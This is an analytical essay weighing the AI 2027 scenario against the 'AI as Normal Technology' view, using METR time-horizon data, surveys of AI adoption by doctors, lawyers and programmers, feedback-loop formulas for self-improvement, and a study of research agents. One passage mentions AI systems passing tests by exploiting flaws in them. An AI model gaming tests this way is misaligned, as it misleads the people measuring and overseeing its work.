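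The forecasters thought the scenario's section for early 2026, about AI automating coding, held up well but the one for mid-2026 did not. In the story, the Chinese government has by then brought the country's AI projects together and given them priority for computing power, but the forecasters saw no sign of this. Their largest numerical error was in forecasting public attention to AI, which had not risen in the survey they had chosen.

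### Testing the curves against METR's later data

By May 2026, thirteen months had passed since the original forecast, long enough for its curves to give noticeably different time horizons. Starting from 15 minutes in April 2025, and leaving out any effect of AI speeding up research, they give these 80% horizons:

| Curve | 80% time horizon in May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Superexponential, first doubling 4.5 months | 141 minutes |
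| Exponential, doubling every 4.5 months | 111 minutes |
| Exponential, doubling every 7 months | 54 minutes |

According to a June 2026 report by the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and experienced forecasters, the best measured value was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026. By 8 May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, the best value had risen to 3 hours 6 minutes.

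Both measurements are well above the 7-month curve, which would not reach 3 hours 6 minutes until about May 2027. Lifland and Jurkovic's 4.5-month doubling time has predicted the following year much better than METR's longer-run trend, although they had been criticised for basing it on a few recent models. If the speedup since 2024 was a one-time boost, as METR had warned it might be, it had not ended by May 2026.

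The measurements don't show which of the two faster curves is more accurate. In April, the best AI was below both curves, and less than three weeks later it was above both. A single new model had doubled the record, while the curves differ by only about 27%. Starting from April 2025, the average doubling time is 4.8 months using the April result and 3.6 months using the May result. An exponential curve with a 3.6-month doubling time fits the May result exactly, and that doubling time is well within the range the forecasters originally allowed.

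The starting date affects the predictions about as much as the shape of the curve does. If the count begins in March 2025, as in the tables for the original model, the three predictions for May 2026 become 174, 130 and 60 minutes. The superexponential curve then comes closest to the latest value, but one measurement is not enough to show that the doubling time has been shrinking.

METR's own estimates also show faster growth. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, found that 50% time horizons had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. But METR changed its set of tasks for that report, so the 15-minute value from 2025 and the 2026 values come from different tests. In March 2026 it also corrected its calculations, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% correction is almost enough to move a measurement from the superexponential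 curve to the exponential one.

METR's set also has few very long tasks. METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview to be at least 16 hours, and it considers any value above 16 hours unreliable. The 80% horizon of about three hours is more reliable, but it comes from a curve fitted to the same tasks. Kokotajlo had noticed that, because of how the curve is fitted, an AI that improves on some of the tasks can end up with a shorter time horizon. He also understood that METR had used more skilled people to time the longer tasks, which makes the human times harder to compare. He didn't expect either problem to make a large difference.

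The results also depend on how METR scores cheating, which is when an AI passes a test by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task. The time horizon is longer if these attempts count as successes rather than failures.

In December 2025, Kokotajlo doubted that the recent speedup was the beginning of superexponential growth, because other benchmarks had sped up too, including some he didn't expect to grow superexponentially. He thought a better explanation was that AI companies had begun to spend much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. They could not keep increasing that spending so quickly once it made up most of their training, so he thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. The results up to May 2026 show no slowdown, but the period he gave has not yet ended.

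Without research speedups, the horizon on the superexponential curve would be twice that on the exponential curve around November 2026, and five times as long around May or June 2027. A superhuman coder in March 2027 would require much faster growth than either curve shows. In typical runs of the original model with that arrival date, the 80% horizon reaches about three working weeks by the end of 2026. Reaching that length from 3 hours 6 minutes in May would take more than five doublings in under eight months, or about one every six weeks.

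METR's current tasks are too short to measure a time horizon of three weeks, and longer tasks are much more expensive to build and to time with human testers. In December 2025, Kokotajlo worried that METR would have largely given up measuring time horizons by 2027. It might then be impossible to tell whether they were still growing at a steady exponential rate or accelerating towards infinity.

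## Is AI spreading through the economy slowly or quickly?

Time horizons measure what AI can do, while Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about how people use it. The two sides disagree even about how people use AI today. Both have real statistics, but in some of them "adoption" means having tried a chatbot, and in others it means relying on one for a diagnosis.

### The evidence for slow diffusion

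Narayanan and Kapoor start with decisions that can seriously harm people. With colleagues, they had listed about 50 uses of what they call predictive optimization, in which an organisation uses machine learning to predict how someone will behave in order to make a decision about them. Courts, for example, use it to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these systems used regression, a decades-old statistical technique, with a small number of hand-picked variables. Few used more complex methods, and none used transformers, the design behind today's language models. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that in these areas the use of AI lags decades behind its invention.

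In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say they think safety is a major reason AI is spreading slowly. Their example is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, the software company that made the tool, found it accurate in its own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis. In the test data, the tool could therefore pick up on diagnoses that doctors had already made, which doesn't help with undiagnosed patients. Such errors are hard to find in complex models, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, courts and regulators to remain slow.

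The list of 50 uses is weaker evidence of slow adoption than it looks. It comes from *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2022), which reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages. The paper argues that systems that make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour are illegitimate unless their developers can show otherwise. It did not measure how fast technology spreads, and in 2022 it could reveal little about how people would use chatbots. An organisation may also keep using regression because more complex methods predict people's behaviour no better, in which case its choice is not a sign of slow adoption.

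For evidence of adoption outside safety-critical work, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on a survey of about 5,000 Americans from Bick, Blandin and Deming's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024). In August 2024, 39.4% of people aged 18 to 64 used generative AI. Among workers, 28% used it for their jobs, including 10.6% who did so every day. Based on how often and how long people used it, Bick and colleagues estimated that AI was assisting 0.5 to 3.5% of all working hours. If it makes that work 25% more productive, the median result of five randomized studies, labour productivity would rise by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points.

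In a revised version with data to late 2024, Bick and colleagues raised their estimate of the share of assisted hours to 1–5%. Workers reported saving time equal to 1.4% of all working hours.

The same survey made headlines because it seemed to show AI spreading faster than the personal computer had. Nearly 40% of adults used generative AI two years after the first mass-market product, compared with 20% for PCs after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a PC was expensive while a chatbot can be free, and that the comparison ignores how much people used each technology. They think AI adoption may have been much slower by some measures. Bick and colleagues found that AI's lead came entirely from use at home, and that workers had taken up the two technologies at about the same rate. That supports the objection about price, but showing that AI adoption was much slower would require comparing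 hours of use, and nobody has provided that comparison.

### Do the most aggressive users set the pace?

In the AI Futures Project's reply, Alexander argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most conservative users, when the most aggressive ones will determine how quickly AI is adopted. He says reoffending scores and sepsis tools dominated the debate in the 2010s because AI could do little else that seemed useful. To adopt a sepsis tool, a hospital had to hold meetings, pay the developer, connect the tool to its systems and train its doctors, and even the most adventurous hospitals are fairly careful.

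A doctor with a chatbot can skip all of this. Alexander, who is a doctor, reports that he and a growing number of colleagues type in a treatment plan and ask the AI whether they have missed anything. He considers this a deeper use of AI than reading a sepsis score, and says this use has mostly bypassed institutions.

Alexander also doubts that people are as cautious as Narayanan and Kapoor believe. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. Its owners took it down briefly, and when it returned, millions of people kept asking it factual questions. His other example is the American tariffs of April 2025, which resembled the answers people got when they asked four popular AI models how to calculate tariffs. The government denied having used AI, and the resemblance alone can't prove that it did.

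Bick's 2024 survey gives mixed support to the idea that workers bypass their employers. It found that 28% of workers used generative AI in August 2024, while a US Census Bureau survey found that 5.4% of firms used AI that February, up from 3.7% in December 2023. Bick and colleagues concluded that people were using it even in firms that had not officially adopted it. However, 27% of workers said their employer encouraged them to use generative AI, and 83% of these workers did, compared with 7% of everyone else. About four fifths of those who used AI at work therefore had an employer who encouraged it, so unauthorised use was not the usual case, although firms may have begun encouraging AI use after their staff had already started.

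Alexander's argument also depends on who the aggressive users are. In AI 2027, the adopters that matter most are AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies face little regulation and can use new models in their own research immediately. For the other two, Alexander cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and $800 million in contracts between the Defense Department and four AI companies. The scenario didn't have such contracts happening until late 2026. These figures are evidence of interest and access, but employees who use AI several times a week may be using it only for minor tasks such as drafting emails.

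The most aggressive users set the pace when one of them can change the outcome for everybody. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this for attackers, pointing out in a May 2026 essay that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. Their argument about misuse instead depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society prepares. Productivity, however, depends on all firms, so a law firm that automates everything adds little to national output until other firms copy it or lose their clients to it. Alexander acknowledges that industrial uses face more barriers, especially where they require robots and refitted factories.

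### What the surveys of doctors, lawyers and programmers measured

Alexander wrote that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Epocrates reported in *The expanding role of AI chatbots in clinical decision-making* (2024) that the number comes from a survey of 107 doctors by the news outlet Fierce Healthcare and Sermo, a social network for doctors. It covers all general-purpose language models, not just ChatGPT. More than 60% of the doctors used them to check drug interactions, and over half used them for help with diagnosis.

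Even a random sample of 107 people would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The larger problem is that doctors who answer surveys on an online network probably use AI more than other doctors do. In Verasight's *Physicians Survey*, 54% of the 840 respondents used no AI in their practice and only 21% used it to support clinical decisions.

Narayanan and Kapoor use figures from the American Medical Association instead. A majority of doctors in its survey used AI, but the survey counted transcribing dictated notes as AI use. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis was 11% in 2023 and about 12% in 2024. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they call asking for second opinions reasonable, because even an unreliable AI can help catch errors. Alexander describes using AI in a similar way himself, so the two sides disagree mainly about how common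 this use is.

| Survey | What counted as use | Share of doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Fierce Healthcare and Sermo, 2024 | Language models in clinical decisions | 76% |
| American Medical Association, 2024 | A chatbot's second opinion on a diagnosis | 12% |
| Verasight | AI to support clinical decisions | 21% |
| American Medical Association, 2026 | Any professional use of AI | 81% |

The Association's surveys are the best evidence of change over time. *AMA Survey* (Pennic, 2026) reports that professional use of AI rose from 38% of doctors in 2023 to just over 80% in 2026, and that the average number of uses per doctor more than doubled to 2.3. Both the number of users and the range of uses grew rapidly, so the one-point rise in second opinions seems a poor guide to the years that followed. But doctors may still not be delegating their judgement. mHealthSpot's *Physician use of AI doubles to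 81%* reports that the most common use among the nearly 1,700 doctors is summarising research and standards of care. HIT Consultant found a similar pattern in a survey by Doximity, another network for doctors, in which literature searches were the most common use and dictating notes was the fastest-growing.

The figure for lawyers comes from Clio, a company that sells software to law firms. Alexander's wording is nearly identical to the headline of LawSites' *AI adoption by legal professionals jumps from 19% to 79%* (2024). Clio surveyed more than 1,000 legal professionals, and 79% had adopted AI "to some extent", according to Law360's *Most Legal Professionals Say They Have Adopted Some AI*. Of those adopters, 34% reported minimal adoption and 8% universal adoption, or about 27% and 6% of everyone surveyed. But Clio claimed in a press release that 79% of lawyers used AI daily, according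 to 2Civility's *Future Law*.

Clio's next survey, covered in Law Times' *AI adoption in mid-size law firms surges fivefold, integration still lags*, separated firms by size. Among firms with at least 20 employees, 93% used AI, and more than half of them used it widely or universally. Among smaller firms, 72% used it, but only one in ten used it extensively. By May 2026, the North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* (2026) reported that lawyers had quickly made AI part of their daily work, while their firms were still sorting out policies, training and connections to existing systems. The lawyers were as quick as Alexander expected, and the firms were slower, as Narayanan and Kapoor expected.

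Alexander used a survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, in which 62% of respondents already used AI to help them code and another 14% planned to do so soon. The survey measures whether programmers use AI at all, so someone who asks it one question a week counts the same as someone who has it write all their code. Alexander also quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who said that AI wrote 30% of the company's code. That figure comes closer to measuring how much programmers rely on AI, but Microsoft sells AI coding tools, and some lines of code are more valuable than others.

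Alexander predicted that all these numbers were the lowest they would ever be, and so far he has been fairly accurate about the direction. The figure for doctors has risen steeply within a single series of surveys. In later surveys, Bick and colleagues put use at work among software developers at 79%, although they asked a different question from Stack Overflow's. Clio's two figures for law firms can't be compared with its earlier figure for individual professionals. The 76% for doctors was an unreliable baseline, so a lower number in a later survey wouldn't prove that use had fallen.

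### Deployment is not diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor's main rejoinder, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, is that people who see rapid adoption often confuse deployment with diffusion. Their most striking example is OpenAI's "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. Almost a year after OpenAI added them to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are enthusiastic users of AI themselves, found this number "pretty depressing".

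Reasoning models are a good example of a capability that people had but didn't use. Their use rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose a suitable model automatically. The obstacle had largely been the need to pick a model from a menu, and OpenAI removed it in one update. Narayanan and Kapoor see this as support for their view that AI companies must work on products as well as models. It also suggests that some delays that seem to come from slow-changing habits can end quickly once a company finds the right design. Electrification, by contrast, required factory owners to rebuild their factories.

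A figure of 1% is also compatible with the argument about aggressive users. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so even a fraction of 1% could be a million people or more. If those people included the programmers and researchers whose work matters most to AI 2027, we could learn little about the scenario from a low average.

The two sides also interpret ChatGPT's early growth differently. A popular chart shows it reaching 100 million users in about two months, much faster than Instagram, Netflix and other well-known services. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* cites the comparison with Instagram and Netflix as a clear example of fast adoption, and Alexander writes that AI appears to be the fastest-spreading technology ever.

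Narayanan and Kapoor call the chart perhaps the most misleading evidence for rapid adoption. Instagram, Facebook and Twitter were of little use until a person's friends joined. Spotify at first required an invitation, and Netflix began with a limited catalogue and charged a subscription. Other apps, such as Pokémon Go and Threads, grew as fast as ChatGPT or faster, and Threads then turned out to be "something of a dud". The chart also ends after two months. Narayanan and Kapoor say ChatGPT took about another year to go from 100 million users to 200 million.

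AI as Normal Technology is right that two months of people trying a product out of curiosity can't show whether they have changed how they work. But the slowdown it points to is still a doubling in a year, which is fast for a product of that size. The chart's flaws make it poor evidence of rapid diffusion, but they don't show that diffusion is slow.

Narayanan and Kapoor had dismissed the feeling that AI was arriving unusually fast as a cognitive bias, because whatever change people are living through seems larger than those they have already adapted to. In September 2025 they wrote that they had been wrong, and that bias might be only a small part of the explanation. People who adopted the internet in the 1990s had to wait for computers and connections to become affordable. Many had already used it at work or at a friend's house, and there were few websites at first, so they learned gradually.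 Now a new AI capability reaches everyone at once, and each person has to decide immediately whether to use it.

Narayanan and Kapoor now accept that the feeling has a real cause, but they think instant deployment has probably made diffusion only slightly faster. They say people usually decide not to use the new capability.

### More users, but no more hours for each

Bick, Blandin and colleagues have kept repeating the survey that produced the 40% figure. Their 2026 paper, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, reports that 62% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in May 2026, up from 39% in August 2024. The share of workers who used it for their jobs rose from 28% to 45% over the same period. These are probably underestimates, because people may not notice AI that is built into other software.

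Yet the average time each of these workers spent using AI per week had not risen since November 2024, when the comparable series begins, even though models improved a great deal over those eighteen months. Alexander had predicted in July 2025 that the time people spend using AI would "go up quickly". By May 2026 total time at work had gone up, but apparently only because more people were using AI. If hours per user stayed the same and the number of users grew by 60%, the share of working hours spent using AI would have risen substantially, from the late-2024 estimate of 1 to 5% to roughly 1.6 to 8%.

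Bick and colleagues describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". More than 20% of workers use generative AI in four out of five occupations, but more than 70% use it in only about one in six. The researchers showed workers up to ten of the main tasks in their occupation and asked which they regularly did with AI. No task had an adoption rate above 70%, so even people who do nearly the same work differ a lot in whether they use AI for it.

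Some details support Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the obstacles. Only 8% of receptionists use AI at work, and clerical workers in general use it less than its abilities would lead one to expect. Bick and colleagues suggest that compliance rules, data privacy rules and modest technical skills may be holding them back. Use is also low for some tasks that involve care or safety, where someone would be liable for a mistake. Experienced users apply AI to more of their tasks, which fits a gradual process of learning.

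Other details fit Alexander's account of who matters. Computer and information research scientists have the highest rate of AI use of any occupation, at 87%, and chief executives are at 80%. Both groups, who develop new technology and run organisations, are well ahead of the average worker. But these rates count anyone who uses AI for some part of the job, including a chief executive who uses it to summarise reports but hasn't yet reorganised the company around it.

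Other surveys don't all show the same trend. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) compares three surveys of AI use at work. Two show continued growth, and the third shows a decline. Nearly 90% of people who use generative AI, at work or elsewhere, use it every week, but only a quarter use it every day.

The Stanford page also has forecasts collected from senior executives in seven countries between May and July 2026. On balance, only 4% of firms expected to go from using no AI to using some over the next three years, and in most of the countries executives expected the use of generative AI to fall. Part of the explanation may be that many firms already count as users, which would make the forecasts weaker evidence for slow diffusion than they seem. A yes-or-no measure would not change if a firm that used AI for one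 small task later gave it half its work.

### Are the two sides measuring the same thing?

The two sides mostly cite evidence about different stages of AI's spread. In his World Bank slides, Narayanan uses a different measure for each stage of his causal chain. He uses benchmarks for methods, experiments on how much AI helps professionals for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for how far organisations and institutions have adapted. Alexander's numbers for doctors, lawyers and programmers all come from surveys, so they can show that early adoption is fast but not that organisations and institutions have adapted. The growth in assisted working hours falls somewhere between early adoption and adaptation.

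Alexander also rejects hours of use as a measure of importance. He argues that people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and that an official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one session. He prefers to measure what people will pay for AI, and that spending is growing unusually quickly. Revenue is harder to dismiss than a survey answer, because a customer who pays every month presumably gets something for it. But revenue can't show whether the customer has become more productive or is only experimenting.

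Economic indicators have so far favoured Narayanan and Kapoor. The journalist Derek Thompson, whom they discuss in their May 2026 essay, agrees that AI has been slow to affect jobs. He observed that American economic growth had been average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that seemed easy to automate.

AI 2027 is compatible with all of this, however, because its sudden change begins inside an AI company in 2027 and doesn't require ordinary firms to have reorganised first. In *AI is not normal technology*, a post on LessWrong, an outside critic makes the related argument that Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from the gradual arrival of AI's effects to the conclusion that AI is normal. The effects might be gradual only at first. One would therefore expect slow diffusion in 2026 on either account, so it favours Narayanan and Kapoor only over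 people who predicted that ordinary workplaces would already have changed.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to become as common as electricity, so a survey in which 90% of workers used it would not refute them. A better test would be whether workers who already use AI give it much more of their work each time the models improve, including work where mistakes have serious consequences. The closest evidence so far, the flat weekly hours up to May 2026, favors Narayanan and Kapoor.

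## Would AI that improves itself escape outside limits?

Slow adoption in hospitals and law firms would not stop AI companies from using their own models to build better ones. This is Alexander's main disagreement with *AI as Normal Technology*, and in the AI Futures Project's reply he complains that the paper treats it as "something of a sideshow". Narayanan and Kapoor answer that their conclusion doesn't depend on it.

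### The two arguments

Narayanan and Kapoor never set out their argument in one place. Put together from several texts, it runs as follows:

1. To do most of what people can do, AI needs knowledge that it can only get by acting in the real world.
2. Experiments on people and organisations are slow and costly, and societies will not let AI companies scale them up quickly.
3. These limits lie outside the AI, so a better design does not remove them.
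4. AI that improves its own design will therefore still become powerful only gradually.

Narayanan writes in his World Bank slides that "learning from the internet is over" and that AI now has to "learn by doing". In the joint Asterisk essay, he and Kapoor describe strong AGI as a property of a system together with its environment. They don't think a company can build it in the lab, for example by scaling up language models. The original Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives drug testing and economic policy as examples of slow experiments. It adds that organisations never write down much of what they know, so AI may have to learn it separately in each industry or even each company. Privacy concerns may also stop organisations from sharing data with AI companies.

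Alexander's argument starts from data efficiency, which is how much an AI learns from a given amount of data:

1. How much real-world experience an AI needs depends on its data efficiency.
2. Data efficiency will improve with more computing power, better algorithms and AI's own help, and there is no reason to expect it to stop at the human level.
3. AI companies face little regulation and can run this process internally.
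4. They could therefore build AI far beyond human ability within years, and that AI could help to overcome whatever obstacles remain.

The two sides disagree about how much of the time it takes to build a better AI is spent waiting for results from the outside world. If that fraction is f and AI did everything else instantly, the whole process would become 1/f times as fast. It would be twice as fast if f were one half, and 20 times as fast if f were 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor think f is large and that better design can't reduce it much, while Alexander thinks better learning will shrink it. Neither side estimates f in this exchange.

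### Teenagers and self-driving cars

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of a slow feedback loop is the self-driving car, which took over two decades to develop. Alexander points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, and that some are passable after ten or twenty hours. He writes that any natural limit on how fast driving can be learned must be very loose. He thinks AI took longer because it learns less from each hour on the road. In his view, anyone who talks of decade-long feedback loops is assuming that AI will never become more data-efficient than it is now, or at least never more than people are.

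In the comments on the AI Futures Project's post, a reader who has taught adults to ride motorcycles objected that learners already have relevant abilities. To turn right, a rider has to point the handlebars left. The reader doesn't teach this and only tells students to look where they want to go. They then steer correctly, and many don't believe the explanation afterward. Since the students have had neither examples of this nor instruction in it, the reader doubted that data efficiency alone could explain their success. People may have evolved abilities, such as keeping their balance, that riding and driving happen to reuse.

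A reply, probably by Alexander, agreed that teenagers start with many skills relevant to driving but suggested that they had learned a good part of those skills earlier. A learner facing a thousandth task can draw on the previous 999, and an AI that had already learned to walk as a humanoid robot might have the same advantage in learning to drive. The reader accepted that if skills transfer this way, an AI with basic motor skills and data efficiency similar to a person's would learn to drive about as fast as a person.

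The objection weakens the example but does not refute it. The twenty hours are the last step in an education that began at birth, so comparing them with the whole development of the self-driving car is unfair. But safety concerns slowed the car's practice in traffic, and teenagers do most of their preparation elsewhere, where mistakes do little harm. An AI that could prepare as well beforehand would need much less practice in traffic.

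No one knows whether AI can do this for most kinds of work. Language models can already learn some tasks from just a few examples in their instructions, but this works only for a limited set of tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that extending it to everything may take many steps, even if it looks like only one is missing.

Alexander also has better evidence that AI is improving than that it is becoming more data-efficient. He relies on Epoch AI's estimates of algorithmic progress, which a reply in the comments summarised as efficiency doubling about every year with computing power held constant. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar figure, reporting that the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 per year. Both figures measure how much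 computing a model needs, not how much data. Another commenter noticed this and wished that data efficiency were improving as quickly.

Cunningham and colleagues cite researchers who expect a shortage of data to hold AI back. They also cite an argument that most algorithmic progress has the same effect as more data, in which case a shortage would be less of an obstacle.

### Learning quickly and getting permission

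Even a perfect learner would have to wait for some results. An AI that learned more from each patient might need fewer patients in a drug trial. But a trial to test whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years would still take five years. The AI might instead predict the outcome from what biologists already know, but a regulator would then have to decide whether to trust the prediction.

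Self-driving cars have the same problem, because a company has to prove that its car is safe as well as make it safe, while a teenager only has to pass a short driving test. Serious crashes are rare, so proving safety takes a great deal of driving no matter how quickly the software learned.

Data efficiency would help much more with the unwritten knowledge inside organisations. A new employee usually learns how an office works in weeks or months, and an AI that learned as efficiently could do the same. Copies of it could learn in thousands of companies at once. Even if privacy rules stopped the copies from sharing what they had learned, each would need only about as long as a new employee. Acquiring unwritten knowledge would then delay progress by months, but Narayanan and Kapoor's argument requires delays of years or decades.

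Much of the case for slow feedback loops depends on data efficiency, but Alexander is wrong that all of it does. Some of it depends on legal and organisational limits. He argues that few of these apply to research inside an AI company, so self-improvement can come first. A company that has superintelligence can then use it to influence bureaucracies and cut red tape. Alexander describes AI's influence on regulation as another possible feedback loop.

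Narayanan and Kapoor's example of American air traffic control counts against Alexander's answer. Nobody there needs convincing that the technology is out of date, so a cleverer argument for replacing it may not achieve much. His answer also assumes that the company can build superintelligence before it runs into outside limits, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny.

AI as Normal Technology also has a weak point here. According to the newsletter of the same name, many limits to AI's power "are (and should be) external" to the systems. But "should be" is a recommendation, and people would have to choose to keep those limits. A government that wanted to win a race against another country could remove many of them without any help from a superintelligence.

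### Established ideas and gradual progress

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI research is progressing as fast as it appears to be. The number of AI papers has been doubling in under two years, but they point out that the field has a history of crowding around popular ideas. For decades it neglected neural networks, the basis of nearly all of today's AI. They cite Johan Chu and James Evans, whose study of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. They suggest that this may be happening in AI now, because one design, the transformer, has dominated for most of the past decade despite its well-known limitations.

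Alexander took Narayanan and Kapoor to mean that AI research might one day become conformist, and agreed that this was a risk. A commenter objected that they were talking about the present. The reply was that a field whose efficiency doubles every year can't be doing too badly, and that keeping a basic design doesn't show that engineers are closed to new ideas, since vehicles developed from oxcarts into bullet trains while still using round wheels.

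That is a good answer to the suggestion that AI research has stalled, but it doesn't show that the transformer can lead to superintelligence. If it can't, someone will have to find a new design, and in September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI researchers might be unusually bad at this compared with other scientists. They also said there were many more unsolved research problems on the way to self-improvement than they had realised.

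The two sides also agree that progress will probably be continuous. Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation to play a gradually increasing role in AI development, and they consider this more likely than "a singular, discontinuous moment" when AI starts to improve itself. Alexander replies that "there are no discontinuities in our model". Exponential and even superexponential curves are continuous, though they can become very steep, so showing that progress has been gradual so far doesn't count against him. The two sides disagree about whether each improvement will make the next one come sooner.

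### How strong is the feedback loop?

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of mostly academic economists led by Tom Cunningham of METR, turn that question into a formula. They look for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if companies add no more researchers or chips. It happens when

a + b × c > 1

Each letter is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1%:

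- **a** is the direct effect of better algorithms on the rate at which people and AI find further improvements.
- **b** is the effect of AI's capabilities on that same rate.
- **c** is the effect of better algorithms on AI's capabilities.

In most industries a is well below 1, because ideas become harder to find, so AI has to make up the difference through b and c. As an invented example, suppose that a is 0.4, b is 0.8 and c is 0.5. The total, a + bc, is 0.8, so each improvement helps with the next but not enough to sustain the pace, and progress slows unless companies keep adding people or chips. If AI becomes more useful in research and b rises to 1.4, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates by itself. The pace of progress doesn't jump when the total passes 1, which fits Alexander's point about Everest.

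The outside limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would lower b or c in this formula. A more capable AI speeds up AI research less if the research also needs human judgement, more computing power for experiments, or data that only the outside world can supply. Fully automating AI research is therefore not enough to guarantee an intelligence explosion, although the mathematician I. J. Good claimed in 1965 that it would be.

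Lifland, whose newer model allows for diminishing returns, said on AXRP that the AI 2027 team was very uncertain about how the feedback loop would develop, but that a very fast one seemed plausible given the values they had estimated. He also thinks a fast loop is more likely if it starts early. In his view, if AI can fully automate coding within a year, that would suggest that large gains in ability take relatively little computing power and algorithmic progress, so the remaining steps to superintelligence should also be quicker.

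Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate how close AI is to self-sustaining acceleration, using the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure its capabilities. Self-sustaining acceleration would require each additional point on the index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents arrived. Over ten points, 9% gains would make research about 2.4 times as productive, short of the roughly four times required. But they find that the effect has been getting stronger, and they don't rule out that it will cross the threshold in the near future.

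The 9% is based on how much AI reportedly helps engineers, and estimates of that vary widely. Being below the threshold also doesn't mean progress is slowing down, because AI companies are adding researchers and chips. The estimate is evidence against the claim that a runaway loop has already begun, but much weaker evidence about 2028.

The same paper distinguishes narrow from broad capabilities. AI might improve very quickly at making AI more efficient without improving nearly as much at other work. Research would then accelerate inside AI companies, while the effects outside remained modest. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this outcome, since they say their argument holds even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast, but AI 2027's forecast depends on broad gains.

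Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. The company did not find a sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

These two findings conflict less than they seem to. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would be only about 1.35 times as fast. Under the same assumptions, a share of 90% would make it ten times as fast. AI 2027 predicts dramatic acceleration only once AI fully automates AI research, so it would also predict a modest effect at 26%. If Claude's ratings of itself are accurate, the rapid rise in its share supports AI 2027 more strongly than the unchanged pace counts against it.

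### Two research projects, two rejections

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can carry out a whole research project. Kapoor, one of the two lead authors, conceived the study with Narayanan, a co-author. The researchers disclose that some of the core team are known for thinking that runaway self-improvement is unlikely to happen soon, and that this could have affected the study's design and interpretation.

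The team chose two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One was about controlling a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, and the other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate. For each paper, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 received the central research question, six days, $3,000 worth of model use and additional computing power for experiments. It could not look up the answer because it was unpublished. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

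The reviewers gave the two papers 2 (rejection) and 1 (strong rejection) out of 6. The agents had done all of the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, but they lacked judgement. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting the loss of accuracy, failed, and concluded that no method of that kind could work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

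The agents also had an AI reviewer, which rejected every draft over fifteen rounds of revision and raised many of the same problems as the human experts. The agents added caveats instead of starting again, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When the team repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in similar ways but used up its budget in about two days.

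Two projects are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the same questions in their own way, and had co-authored the study. Still, the team doesn't seem to have designed the study to make the agents fail. It improved the software around them after trial runs, gave them an extra day, and released the expert reviews. Before seeing any results, collaborators gave the agents a median 30% chance of a weak acceptance or better. Nine of eleven expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, which was too pessimistic.

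Kirgis and colleagues also could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited its abilities in advanced AI research. They acknowledge that they don't know how much of the work at AI companies is open-ended in this way. Much of it may be improving results on a known measure, and agents have already beaten experts at that in some tests.

The result is good evidence that AI could not yet do AI research by itself in mid-2026. It isn't much evidence against AI 2027, in which AI masters coding first and only later gains the judgement to choose experiments. It also doesn't support the claim about outside limits, because the agents failed through their own weaknesses, which a better model might not have, rather than because of regulators, slow experiments or missing data.

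The study offers some evidence on whether AI could free the field from its established ideas, a question Narayanan and Kapoor left open in their original essay. The agents' first ideas resembled those of the human authors, and when these failed, the agents mostly narrowed them. This suggests that research agents like those of 2026 would be more likely to add to the crowding around established ideas than to relieve it.

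### Is self-improvement a crux after all?

Narayanan and Kapoor say their thesis holds even if AI begins to improve itself, but they concede in a footnote to AI as Normal Technology that "it is more likely that we're wrong if RSI [recursive self-improvement] is achieved". The joint essay repeats the footnote.
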